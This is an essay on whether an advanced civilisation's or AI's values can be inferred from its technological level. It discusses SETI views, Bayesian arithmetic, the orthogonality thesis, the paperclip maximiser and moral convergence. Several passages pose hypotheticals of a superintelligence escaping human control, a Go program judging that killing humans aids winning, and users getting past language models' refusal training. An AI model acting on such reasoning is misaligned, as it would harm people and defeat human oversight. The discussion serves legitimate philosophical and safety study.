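# Can a civilisation's values be inferred from its technological level?

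## What it means to infer values from technology

Whether a civilisation's values follow from its technological level is a question for both philosophy and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). It concerns beings far more capable than present-day humans, such as an old civilisation around another star or a machine mind that has surpassed its makers. Because nobody has met such beings, writers tend to assume only that they have great technical ability, and reason from that to what they would want.

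Writers disagree about whether an advanced civilisation is likely to be benevolent. Among those who think it is, the SETI astronomer Jill Tarter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Is anybody out there?* (2018), that visitors able to reach Earth would have an old technology, and that she could not see how a technology grows old unless its owners outgrow the aggression that probably helped make them clever. *Counting on Beauty* (2008), a paper on interstellar messages, goes further and argues that a civilisation cannot prolong its life with superior science and inferior morals. In *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Borisenko (2026) argued that hostile starfarers would be a "rare statistical anomaly" because loners lack the mutual defence that cooperating neighbours have.

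The contrary inference is that anyone who crosses interstellar space must be a conqueror. In Watts's 2006 science-fiction novel *Blindsight*, a fictional school of "Historians" argues this under the slogan "Technology Implies Belligerence". They hold that tools exist to force the world into shapes it would not otherwise take, and that comfortable peoples stop inventing them. A people can adapt to bad weather until it no longer matters, and only an intelligent enemy keeps posing new threats. The Historians conclude that whoever has the best machines has probably never stopped fighting. Stephen Hawking drew a similar warning from human history.

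The public seems unconvinced by either inference. In YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026), an April poll of 1,105 US adults, 65% thought it very or somewhat likely that aliens would be far more technologically advanced than humans, but only 30% thought it likely that they would be more moral. At least 35% therefore thought superior technology likely without thinking superior morals likely. When asked about aliens' intentions, 41% expected them to come in peace and 36% expected hostility.

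### Abilities, goals and attitudes

A civilisation's *technological level* is the range of physical changes it is able to bring about, whatever it chooses to do. The best-known measure is the scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. In its usual modern reading, Type I commands the energy of a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses the continuous form

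K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

with P in watts. Humanity's 1.9 × 10¹³ watts give K = 0.73. Gurses then divides P by the energy it costs to set one two-valued feature of matter (a bit in a memory, say, or the spin of an electron) to a chosen state. The result is the number of such operations a civilisation could perform each second. Both numbers measure capacity. A watt counts the same in a hospital and in a weapons factory, which is what an unbiased test of the inference needs, because a measure with values already built into it would make the inference circular. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) contains an example of the danger. Among the alternatives to Kardashev's scale it considers how far a species has extended its life span, and then points out that this could depend on how much the species cares about individuals.

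*Intelligence* here means what the philosopher Nick Bostrom means by it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, with no assumption about moral insight. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. In what follows, "values" means final goals and their relative weights. Suppose a civilisation takes apart an asteroid to build a telescope, purely to learn about the early universe. The metal and the telescope are instrumental goals, and the knowledge is the final goal. An onlooker would see the mining, which would look much the same if the telescope were for finding targets.

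The *Singularity* is a hypothetical runaway growth in intelligence beyond the human level, for instance through machines that design ever better machines. A *post-Singularity mind* is a product of that process, probably artificial or heavily modified. Its values may be harder to guess than an alien's. Bostrom expects an evolved creature to care about things like food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

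A civilisation can take one of three attitudes towards humanity. It is *benevolent* if it gives human interests positive weight, *indifferent* if it gives them none, and *hostile* if it aims to harm or remove humanity, whether as an end or as a means. These categories describe a civilisation's attitude rather than the outcome of contact. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) sorts imagined encounters into beneficial, neutral and harmful by their effect on people, so a well-meaning visitor who carries a disease belongs in the harmful group. Tarter is optimistic about extraterrestrials' intentions but also allows for unintended consequences.

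### Three separate questions

The claim that technology reveals values can mean at least three things:

1. Technology *entails* certain values, so that a civilisation without them could not have it.
2. Technology makes certain values *more probable*.
3. Technology lets an observer *predict conduct*, even with the values unknown.

Entailment is the boldest claim and the easiest to refute, since a single possible counterexample is enough. People who argue for it also tend to arrive at the politics they started with. Around the start of 2023 the economist Pierre Lemieux argued on Econlib that starflight needs free speech, constant criticism and efficient markets, and that a centralised, authoritarian society could therefore never develop and sustain it. The Soviet novelist Ivan Yefremov had taken a view that can hardly be right if Lemieux's is. He held that people mature enough for interstellar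 exploration would have left behind capitalism and the mutual suspicion it supposedly caused. His 1959 novella "The Heart of the Serpent" was, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Yefremov, Ivan*, a reply to Murray Leinster's "First Contact" (1945), a story full of such suspicion.

Lemieux acknowledges that his argument assumes aliens obey the same social-scientific laws as humans. This assumption is the argument's weak point. As one of his readers pointed out, central planning fails largely because humans need prices to coordinate in large numbers, and another species, or its robots, might not need them.

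*What intelligent alien life can tell us about morality*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, separates the first two questions. It finds "no necessary logical connection" between technological progress and moral behaviour, and cites human history, in which morals have lagged behind technology. Yet it considers a weak link at least mildly plausible, because moral thinking has also improved a good deal since the industrial revolution began. These claims are compatible, just as height is evidence of weight even though tall people need not be heavy. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal could in principle go with almost any degree of intelligence. This also rules out entailment, but leaves open which goals are likely at a given level of intelligence.

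Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. The first two infer the agent's goals, either from what its designers wanted, trusting their competence, or from the human template whose motives it inherited. The third looks for instrumental reasons that hold under a wide range of final goals, much as one can predict, without knowing the destination, that a motorist on a long journey will stop for fuel.

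Tarter made a prediction of this kind in 2012, reported in *Sci-Fi Movies Are Wrong About Aliens, E.T. Hunter Jill Tarter Says*: beings with the technology to visit Earth would not need slaves, food or other planets. She doesn't appeal to their kindness, but she does make an assumption about their values, which is that their wants are limited enough for their technology to have met them at home. A civilisation that wanted as much of something as possible would have a use for another planet at any level of technology. Borisenko makes the stronger argument that carrying goods between stars costs more than the goods are worth. This rules out plunder, but not settlement or an attack on a possible rival.

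### The probability form

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the second question exact:

P(values | technology) ∝ P(technology | values) × P(values)

The left side is the probability that a civilisation has certain values, given that it has the technology. P(values), the *prior*, is the probability we would assign to those values before hearing about the technology. P(technology | values), the *likelihood*, is the probability that a civilisation with those values acquires the technology. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities themselves, we multiply the prior by the likelihood for each type of values, then divide each product by the total so that the results add up to 1.

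Suppose civilisations come in three types, benevolent, indifferent and hostile, each with a prior probability of 1/3. If 1% of each type achieve starflight, multiplying each prior by 1% gives three equal products, so each type still has a probability of 1/3. An observer who learns that a civilisation has starflight therefore learns nothing about its values. The probabilities are also 1/3 each if only one in a billion of each type achieve starflight, so its difficulty makes no difference.

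Only unequal likelihoods shift the estimate. Let the chances of reaching starflight be 6%, 3% and 1%:

| Type | Prior | Chance of starflight | Product | Probability given starflight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 1/3 | 6% | 0.0200 | 60% |
| Indifferent | 1/3 | 3% | 0.0100 | 30% |
| Hostile | 1/3 | 1% | 0.0033 | 10% |

Entailment is the limiting case, in which the likelihood is zero for every type but one.

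The priors matter as much as the likelihoods. If hostile civilisations start out ten times as common as each of the other types, then with the same likelihoods of 6%, 3% and 1%, a starfaring civilisation has a 53% chance of being hostile. So even if benevolent civilisations are more likely to achieve starflight, most starfaring civilisations could still be hostile.

Most of the arguments above are about the likelihood term. The optimists' usual reason is the *survival filter*, the argument that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves before they become very advanced. Watts's Historians think that peaceful ones never bother to become advanced. Both claims can be true, because the likelihood is the chance of developing the technology multiplied by the chance of surviving long enough to use it. If hostile civilisations were three times as likely as benevolent ones to develop starflight and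 a third as likely to survive it, the two effects would cancel and starflight would again be no evidence either way. Tarter's remark allows for both effects, since she grants that aggression probably helped in the early stages.

She also describes civilisations that change type as they develop, which the table leaves out because its types are fixed. The formula can include these changes if "values" means the values a civilisation holds at the time of the encounter. The likelihoods then have to reflect both how technological development affects a civilisation's values and which civilisations don't survive it.

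The inference also depends on whether the evidence is that a civilisation has starflight or that it has come to Earth. Practical Ethics raises the possibility that real moral progress makes a species lose interest in exploring space, in which case any visitors would be untypical. If 5% of the benevolent starfarers in the table's 60/30/10 population, 10% of the indifferent and 50% of the hostile ever visited a planet like Earth, about 45% of visitors would be hostile, though only 10% of starfarers are.

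All these percentages are invented, and nobody has real ones to replace them. Baum and colleagues declined to estimate probabilities for their scenarios. Tarter said of her disagreement with Hawking that neither of them had any data apart from the history of one planet. The formula shows that an argument from technology to values must explain why some values make the technology easier to reach, or to keep, than others do.

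### From machines to minds, and from minds to a civilisation

So far we have treated a civilisation as a single agent that both has technology and wants things. This assumes that we can infer the intelligence of a technology's current holders from the technology itself, and the values of a whole civilisation from the minds of its individuals.

A reader of Lemieux's post objected that a liberal society can turn illiberal and keep relying on its existing machines for a very long time. Its technology would then be evidence about its ancestors' values. How serious this problem is depends partly on how technological level is defined. On Gurses's measure, the heirs rank as high as their ancestors for as long as the power stations run. Borisenko defines the level as the ability to work out what could be built, and how, given time and resources, so heirs who can only operate the machines drop to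 a lower level. An observer with a telescope would have trouble telling whether a civilisation could design its machines or only operate them. The observer may even have found a machine whose makers are gone. Baum and colleagues' scenarios include self-replicating probes, which build copies of themselves from whatever they find, as a source of unintended harm.

Intelligence need not produce technology. Vinn (2026), in *Is Technological Civilization the Universal Culmination of Intellectual Evolution?*, treats technology as compensation for weakness: writing makes up for poor memory, and instruments for dull senses. On this view, a mind with boundless memory, unlimited senses and no death to fear would need no technology, and a civilisation that created such minds might abandon its machines. This is a thought experiment, and Vinn leaves open how any physical system could have boundless memory.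 But even if no such minds exist, some very intelligent beings may do without large machines. If so, the civilisations that astronomers could detect are a biased sample of the intelligent ones, and their values may be unrepresentative too.

Inferring "a civilisation's values" from those of individuals is even less certain. Baum and colleagues argue that an intelligent civilisation can be heterogeneous, citing humanity as proof, since we would probably divide fiercely over whether to welcome aliens or fight them. They imagine an alien civilisation changing how it treats us after a shift of power within it, or several factions from one home world approaching Earth with different aims. *Brane Worlds, the Subanthropic Principle and the Undetectability Conjecture* extends the point to individuals, suggesting that an advanced civilisation might have laws protecting primitive beings, and criminals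 or unscrupulous scientists who break them. Even Lemieux, who is so confident about the society as a whole, concedes that the aliens who land here could be its outlaws.

A civilisation's "values" can mean what most of its members want, what its rulers want, or what its institutions in fact pursue. These can differ. If nine in ten members are benevolent but the other tenth own the starships, the values of the starship owners matter most to anyone the civilisation reaches.

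Sometimes there is no collective preference to find. Take three equal factions deciding whether to ignore Earth, trade with it or settle it:

- The first prefers ignoring to trading, and trading to settling.
- The second prefers trading to settling, and settling to ignoring.
- The third prefers settling to ignoring, and ignoring to trading.

Two of the three factions then prefer ignoring to trading, two prefer trading to settling, and two prefer settling to ignoring. The majority's preferences are circular, although each faction's are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of voting in 1785. A civilisation in that state might ignore, trade or settle, depending on who sets the order of the votes.

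A single post-Singularity mind that ran everything could escape the difficulty, since only its final goals would have any effect. Post-Singularity minds could also make the difficulty worse. Bostrom notes that advanced software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and rewrite their own personalities, until their population resembled a "functional soup" more than a society of persons. He suggests that, for some purposes, it would make more sense to distinguish these agents by their final values than by their bodies or memories.

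## The case that intelligence can serve any goal

The main philosophical argument against inferring a civilisation's values from its abilities is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom set out in 2012. He was writing about artificial minds, but his reasoning applies to any agent, including a civilisation that acts as a single agent.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with the space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. He gives the example of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different to us only because we judge them on a scale fitted to humans. Their brains were nearly identical in structure, and a mind from elsewhere in the space could differ from both of them far more than they differed from each other. People tend to forget this when they imagine other beings. Bostrom cites the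 AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists probably hadn't considered why a giant insect would be attracted to a woman.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at finding means to ends, so the search for a good plan can run in much the same way whatever the plan is for. A route-finding program works equally well for an ambulance and a getaway car. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent with that combination. His thesis is that more or less every point represents a logically possible agent.

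The "more or less" covers several exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold complicated motives. A goal may also have to guide a mind's decisions to count as that mind's goal, and this may take some intelligence. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), also excludes goals that are too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes the agent twenty years to look up, and every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence. He concedes that the thesis is literally false without such exclusions. These exceptions don't show that advanced civilisations must be kind, because they remove goals that are too complicated or that undermine the agent's intelligence, and a cruel goal need not be either.

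### If beliefs can motivate

One obvious objection to the thesis is that enough intelligence would lead any mind to certain beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would make it want to act accordingly. The 18th-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. Someone who believes the house is on fire runs outside because they also want to live. If Hume was right, a mind could learn everything there is to know about goodness and have no desire to act on it.

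Hume's theory is controversial, so Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could survive without it, any one of which would be enough. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, much as a smoker can sincerely believe he should quit, feel moved to do so, and still light up. A very intelligent agent might also be brilliant at physics and strategy without ever acquiring the motivating beliefs. Or someone might build a powerful system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to human beliefs or desires, in which case a theory of how the two interact would not apply.

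Bostrom also discusses a character from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), who cares in the ordinary way about his future pleasures and pains unless they fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that when Tuesday comes he will suffer and mind it like anyone else. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man's planning may be flawless. He could compare surgeons and prices before booking an operation without anaesthetic for a Tuesday. He would then be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense, even if he is blind to reasons that a fully rational person would respond to. A mind could be blind to moral facts in the same way, if there are any.

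This defence requires Bostrom to define "intelligence" narrowly. Someone who thinks that wisdom includes caring about the right things can accept the thesis and add that it is not about wisdom. But the narrow sense seems right for our question. Starships and telescopes are evidence that somebody can plan. An optimist who also takes them as evidence of wisdom would have to argue separately that building them requires it.

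### Armstrong's arguments from construction

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supports a narrower version of the thesis by asking which agents could exist, which lets him avoid the dispute over moral facts. He opens with a list of scientists who range from the humanitarian Darwin through the vindictive Newton to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Armstrong takes the list only as a hint that high intelligence does not determine a person's ethics. The hint is weak because hand-picked examples can't show whether intelligence and decency go together on average, and a list of humans provides little evidence about other kinds of minds.

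Armstrong's main argument starts from AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI is about as good at collecting reward as any agent could be, and it works with any reward signal. No computer could run it, but Armstrong imagines asking something like it to design a physically possible machine that pursues a goal G as effectively as it can. If this imaginary engineer would succeed, then a highly intelligent agent with goal G is possible, whether or not anyone ever builds one.

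Anyone who denies the thesis has to hold that for some goal G the engineer would fail. Armstrong points out that they must also hold that a human society would fail to build such a machine even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and huge resources, and that no course of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. Since a society can itself pursue goals, they must also hold that no well-resourced society, human or alien, could effectively pursue G. This last consequence is hard to believe. Human societies have organised themselves around building pyramids, saving souls and exterminating their neighbours, and it's difficult to think of a goal that a determined technological society couldn't take up.

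Armstrong replies to the objection that such minds are possible but that every mind would drift towards the same few goals as it grew more intelligent. He argues that if the makers wanted goal G and suspected that their machine would drift away from it, they would do everything they could to prevent this, so the objection holds only if nearly all such attempts fail. He adds that the difficulty of building in a chosen goal is no evidence that goals converge, because mistakes could just as well give machines a wider range of goals.

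He also argues from *oracles*, superintelligent systems that only answer questions, such as what would follow from a given policy. A machine of ordinary human intelligence with goal G could use an oracle to predict the result of each of its options, then take the one that serves G best. It might overlook options that a superintelligence would spot, but it could ask the oracle to suggest some. Together, the two would behave like a superintelligence with goal G. To block the argument, a critic has to claim that nobody could build an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. This is probably Armstrong's best argument, because it gives a concrete way of separating prediction from motivation.

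Armstrong argues only that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the possible final goals of minds that humans could build. He does not claim to have proved the thesis for such minds.

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration of the thesis is the *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave this goal as an example of a "completely arbitrary" one. He later suggests that such a machine might come about if well-meaning programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals, and that it might then turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

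It is unclear who thought of the example first. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits Bostrom. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, credits him instead. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclip-making AIs on a mailing list in March 2003. Bostrom presented his paper that summer but presumably wrote it earlier.

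Bostrom and Yudkowsky also meant different things by it. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The difference matters when trying to guess an alien machine's goal. If its makers specified the goal badly, it is at least a distorted version of something they cared about. A machine told to increase happiness might fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, from which an observer could perhaps infer that its makers smiled. If the goal arose inside the machine by accident, even complete knowledge of the makers' intentions might not help.

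A paperclip maximiser has no ill will towards anyone. It is indifferent to humans if its mining kills them as a side effect, and hostile only if it tries to remove them because they are in the way.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by its present one, though many readers feel it would surely notice how pointless paperclips are. If the machine considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips that would result, and keeping its present goal would nearly always produce more. A machine that did switch to something worthier would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something better to do.

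Häggström allows for exceptions when other agents are involved. Suppose a more powerful machine wants to preserve ecosystems and can read the paperclip maximiser's source code. It captures the maximiser and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its own goal. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites itself to adopt the new goal.

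Because of cases like this, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) splits the thesis into a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that nearly every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in any environment, and the weak form holds that each combination is possible in some environment. The kidnapping contradicts only the strong form. A civilisation surrounded by stronger ones might therefore be unable to keep certain goals, however intelligent it was, and its values could be evidence about its neighbours as much as about itself.

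### Evolved aliens and their artificial successors

Bostrom's evolved alien probably cares about things like food and injury, which makes it easier to predict than a machine. If its species is social, it may also be loyal to its own group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. But we couldn't infer its attitude to humans from these traits, because groups with strong internal loyalty can be hospitable to strangers or massacre them.

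Bostrom also suggests that a machine's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. He expects simple goals like these to be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

The oldest civilisations may consist of such machines. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues for this in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), an essay first published by Nautilus in 2016. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Skull size and metabolism limit a brain, whereas a machine can expand, copy itself, keep backups and survive interstellar journeys that would be hard for living things. Judging from the human case, Schneider thinks a species may take only a few hundred years to become "postbiological", a term she also applies to heavily enhanced living minds.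 She lists Paul Davies, Steven Dick, Martin Rees and the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak among those who share her view.

Much of the argument rests on time, because the oldest civilisations could be billions of years older than ours. If a civilisation spends 300 years as a technological but biological society and then a million years as machines, someone who comes across it at a random moment has about a 0.03% chance of finding it in the biological stage. This figure assumes that the machines last and that the civilisation makes a transition which humans, the only known technological species, have not completed and which some species may refuse. But if Schneider and Shostak are right, very advanced technology is evidence of the kind of mind whose goals are hardest to infer from evolution.

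Schneider allows that the first superintelligences might keep biological goals such as survival and reproduction, but she expects that machines able to improve themselves could soon change beyond recognition. She also suggests that a machine's values may depend on whether it is conscious. A conscious machine could recognise experience in us and value it, just as most people recoil from killing a chimpanzee but not from eating an apple. She suspects that the most intelligent systems will not be conscious, because humans need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks and hardly anything would be unfamiliar to a superintelligence. If Bostrom is right, consciousness is only weakly linked to kindness anyway, since makers could give an unconscious machine the goal of protecting living things, and a conscious machine could recognise suffering without minding it.

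### From possible goals to probable ones

The thesis that a mind could have any goal is only about what is possible, so it does not imply that a mind probably has a strange one. A short entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, makes the stronger claim that an alien will have "in all probability, alien values", and that the range is wider still if the alien did not evolve. An older version of LessWrong's *Complexity of value* argues that since values can vary freely with intelligence, "a random AGI" is highly unlikely to hold human ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with the full range of human mental abilities.) These conclusions may well be true, but they also require a probability distribution over goals, which Bostrom does not supply.

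Write I for a level of intelligence and G for a final goal. Bostrom claims that for nearly every pair (I, G), an agent with both is possible. It does not follow that

P(G | I) = P(G),

which would mean that learning how intelligent an agent is tells us nothing about its goals. Nor does it follow that all goals are equally probable. A bag can contain marbles of a thousand different colours even if 99% of the marbles are red.

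Goals can't all be equally probable, because there are infinitely many of them. An agent could want to make exactly one paperclip, or exactly two, and so on. Probabilities have to add up to 1, but infinitely many equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity otherwise. Some goals must therefore be more probable than others, and somebody has to say which. One option is to favour simple goals by halving the probability for every extra binary digit in a goal's shortest description. If "maximise paperclips" took 100 digits and human values took 1,000, human values would be about 10²⁷¹ times less probable. A different rule could give a completely different answer.

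Yudkowsky's argument that human values are a small and complex target supports this case. The philosopher William Frankena listed many things that people seem to want for their own sake, such as life, knowledge, beauty, friendship and freedom. According to the newer version of LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, these don't reduce to one another, and no single page of computer code could capture them all. Yudkowsky adds that human values are fragile, meaning that losing just one can ruin the result. His example in an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his writings, is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it for ever. Boredom's usefulness doesn't make it universal, because a mind can explore for as long as exploring is useful without wanting novelty for its own sake.

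Yudkowsky gives a good reason to think that a process not aimed at human values will miss them, but this leaves open how often processes are aimed at them. Treating goals as random draws can be misleading. Under the rule that favours short descriptions, for example, human values are extremely improbable, yet billions of people have them, because evolution and upbringing do not draw goals at random.

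Even if only a small share of possible value systems resemble ours, the share that are benevolent could be larger. A civilisation could be baffled by music and friendship and still give some weight to what other creatures want. "Let others have what they want" may be much simpler to specify than Frankena's list, though a machine would still have to work out who counts as an "other" and what it means to want something. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that aliens would share our tastes than to doubt that they would give any weight to what we want.

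Even if the thesis is true, an observer might predict a machine's goals from what its designers wanted or from the human mind they copied. But Bostrom warns that copying a brain into software, or enhancing the copy later, could corrupt its motives. Armstrong expects real designers to aim for a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to them that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

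For an old civilisation run by machines, this shifts the question back to the machines' makers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the civilisations that build such successors are benevolent towards outsiders, 30% are indifferent and 10% are hostile. They pass on their values 70% of the time, and every failure produces a machine with some arbitrary goal that gives outsiders no weight. Then 42% of the successors are benevolent, 51% are indifferent and 7% are hostile. Failures of design would therefore make both benevolence and hostility rarer, as long as neither tends to arise by accident. Technological level could still matter modestly, because a more capable civilisation may be better at passing on its values. Its machines would then be a better guide to what their makers wanted, though we still wouldn't know what that was.

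*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* draws a suitably cautious conclusion from the thesis. Training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, so nobody should be *extremely* confident in advance that it will be safe. Similarly, the thesis seems to be a reason not to be sure that an advanced alien civilisation is benevolent, but it doesn't make benevolence improbable.

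### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who worry about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they argue that a machine could escape human control, they mean *general* intelligence, like ours but greater. When they argue that it could have any goal, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept each claim in its own sense, but deny that together they make a sound argument that superintelligence threatens humanity.

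Müller and Cannon's argument depends on the ability to step outside a task. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, that it has an opponent who can be bribed, and that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They then imagine a vastly improved Go program that is supposed to be able to think that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary and argue that a mind that can question everything else should be able to question its goals.

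Häggström agrees that it could, but he distinguishes considering a proposition from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a fool to conclude that it is. It can also consider whether killing all humans would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and the killing would not reduce its wins, the correct answer is no. If "bad" means "causes suffering", the correct answer may be yes, but a machine whose only goal is to win at Go has no reason to act on that answer. In Häggström's view, all the machine's reflections serve its existing goal, so all intelligence is instrumental.

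He concedes that his reply would fail if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and feel compelled to obey. He also concedes that it is slightly circular, because it assumes that final goals are stable when their stability is in dispute. The reply works for a machine with one definite goal, which it can use to judge any alternative. But Bostrom noted in 2003 that humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may have no identifiable top goal. A mind like that has no settled standard for judging its values, so reflection can change them. Müller and Cannon may therefore be right about people and evolved aliens, even if they are wrong about paperclip maximisers.

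But the ability to revise goals doesn't determine where the revisions lead. Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of goals, and asks how many endpoints such paths can have. Under the orthogonality thesis nearly every goal is a possible endpoint, while under complete moral convergence there is only one. There could also be an intermediate number, such as a few dozen. Reflective civilisations would then be somewhat predictable, but an observer would still need to know which goals each had started with.

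### Knowledge, values and the frame problem

In August 2026 the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen raised a more radical objection in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, arguing that a mind cannot be highly intelligent in the real world if its knowledge and values are separate. He starts from living things, such as an animal that spits out a bitter berry because its ancestors evolved to taste bitterness as a sign of deadly poison. The taste is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it will cause illness. Vision similarly picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the rest. Knowledge and values evolved together, and values determine what deserves attention.

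Heylighen argues that artificial minds need such filters too, because of the *frame problem*, the impossibility of examining everything that might be relevant. A chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. And the real world is far less orderly than chess. He thinks a machine that judged every action solely by its effect on the number of paperclips would face too many possibilities to examine. To remove all obstacles to its plan, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, then every remedy for each, and then how the remedies interfere with one another.

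Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, avoid this by learning from human writing which continuations of a text are plausible. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values in the process. If someone asks such a model for the most efficient paperclip factory, it won't propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that a mind obsessed with a single goal would be confined to a small niche.

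Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen. Müller and Cannon cite AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level and has no goal except to win. Instead of examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, it learned which moves are worth considering by playing against itself. It does need a sense of relevance, as Heylighen says, but only of relevance to winning, which it learned in training without needing any human or ethical values. Heylighen can answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that such shortcuts don't carry over to the open world of weather, politics and people. Whether they do is the central disagreement, and the chess figure doesn't settle it, because it rules out only exhaustive search, which no successful player relies on.

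His list of obstacles has a similar weakness. A farmer can clear a field without listing everything that might go wrong. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would need only a plan that worked better than its opponents' plans, not the best possible one.

Human beings are also evidence against a tight link between knowledge and values. We all inherit much the same value-laden senses, yet Armstrong's examples of human motives range from those of saints and firefighters to those of serial killers and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions. If a shared evolutionary history allows such different goals within one species, it can't determine the goals of intelligent life in general.

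Language models fit Bostrom's idea of inheritance quite well. A system trained on human writing picks up human values from that writing, which is consistent with the thesis because the thesis does not claim that all existing minds have arbitrary goals. Heylighen himself thinks that developers must train models to refuse requests for help with bombs or blackmail, and that users can sometimes get round this training. This suggests that a model's knowledge can serve ends that conflict with its usual values.

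Heylighen's argument is more persuasive as a claim about which minds are *likely*. Living things have many partly conflicting values that limit one another, and he thinks this makes them adaptable. If minds with many values do better in an unpredictable universe, an old civilisation is more likely to have many competing values than to pursue a single goal like a paperclip maximiser. Those values might still not include concern for outsiders. A species that trained its machines on its own literature would presumably pass on its own values, whatever they were, just as humans are doing.

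## The case that advanced minds would come to share moral values

*Moral convergence* is the claim that sufficiently advanced minds would come to hold, and act on, the same moral values. If it is true, a high technological level is strong evidence about values, because it would hardly matter what a civilisation's ancestors or the makers of its machines had wanted. The exception that Häggström conceded to the orthogonality thesis, moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey, depends on four premises:

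1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover them.
3. Any mind that grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. This motive outweighs the mind's other motives.

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), examines a version of the argument with the first three premises, which he takes from Häggström's earlier work. The fourth premise is also necessary, because a mind can be motivated weakly by one thing and strongly by another.

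Philosophers call the first premise *moral realism* and the third *moral internalism*. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Polls of philosophers don't settle whether the premises are true, but the conclusion becomes less certain with each uncertain premise it relies on. Someone who gave each of the four premises a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 32% chance.

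### Knowing what is right

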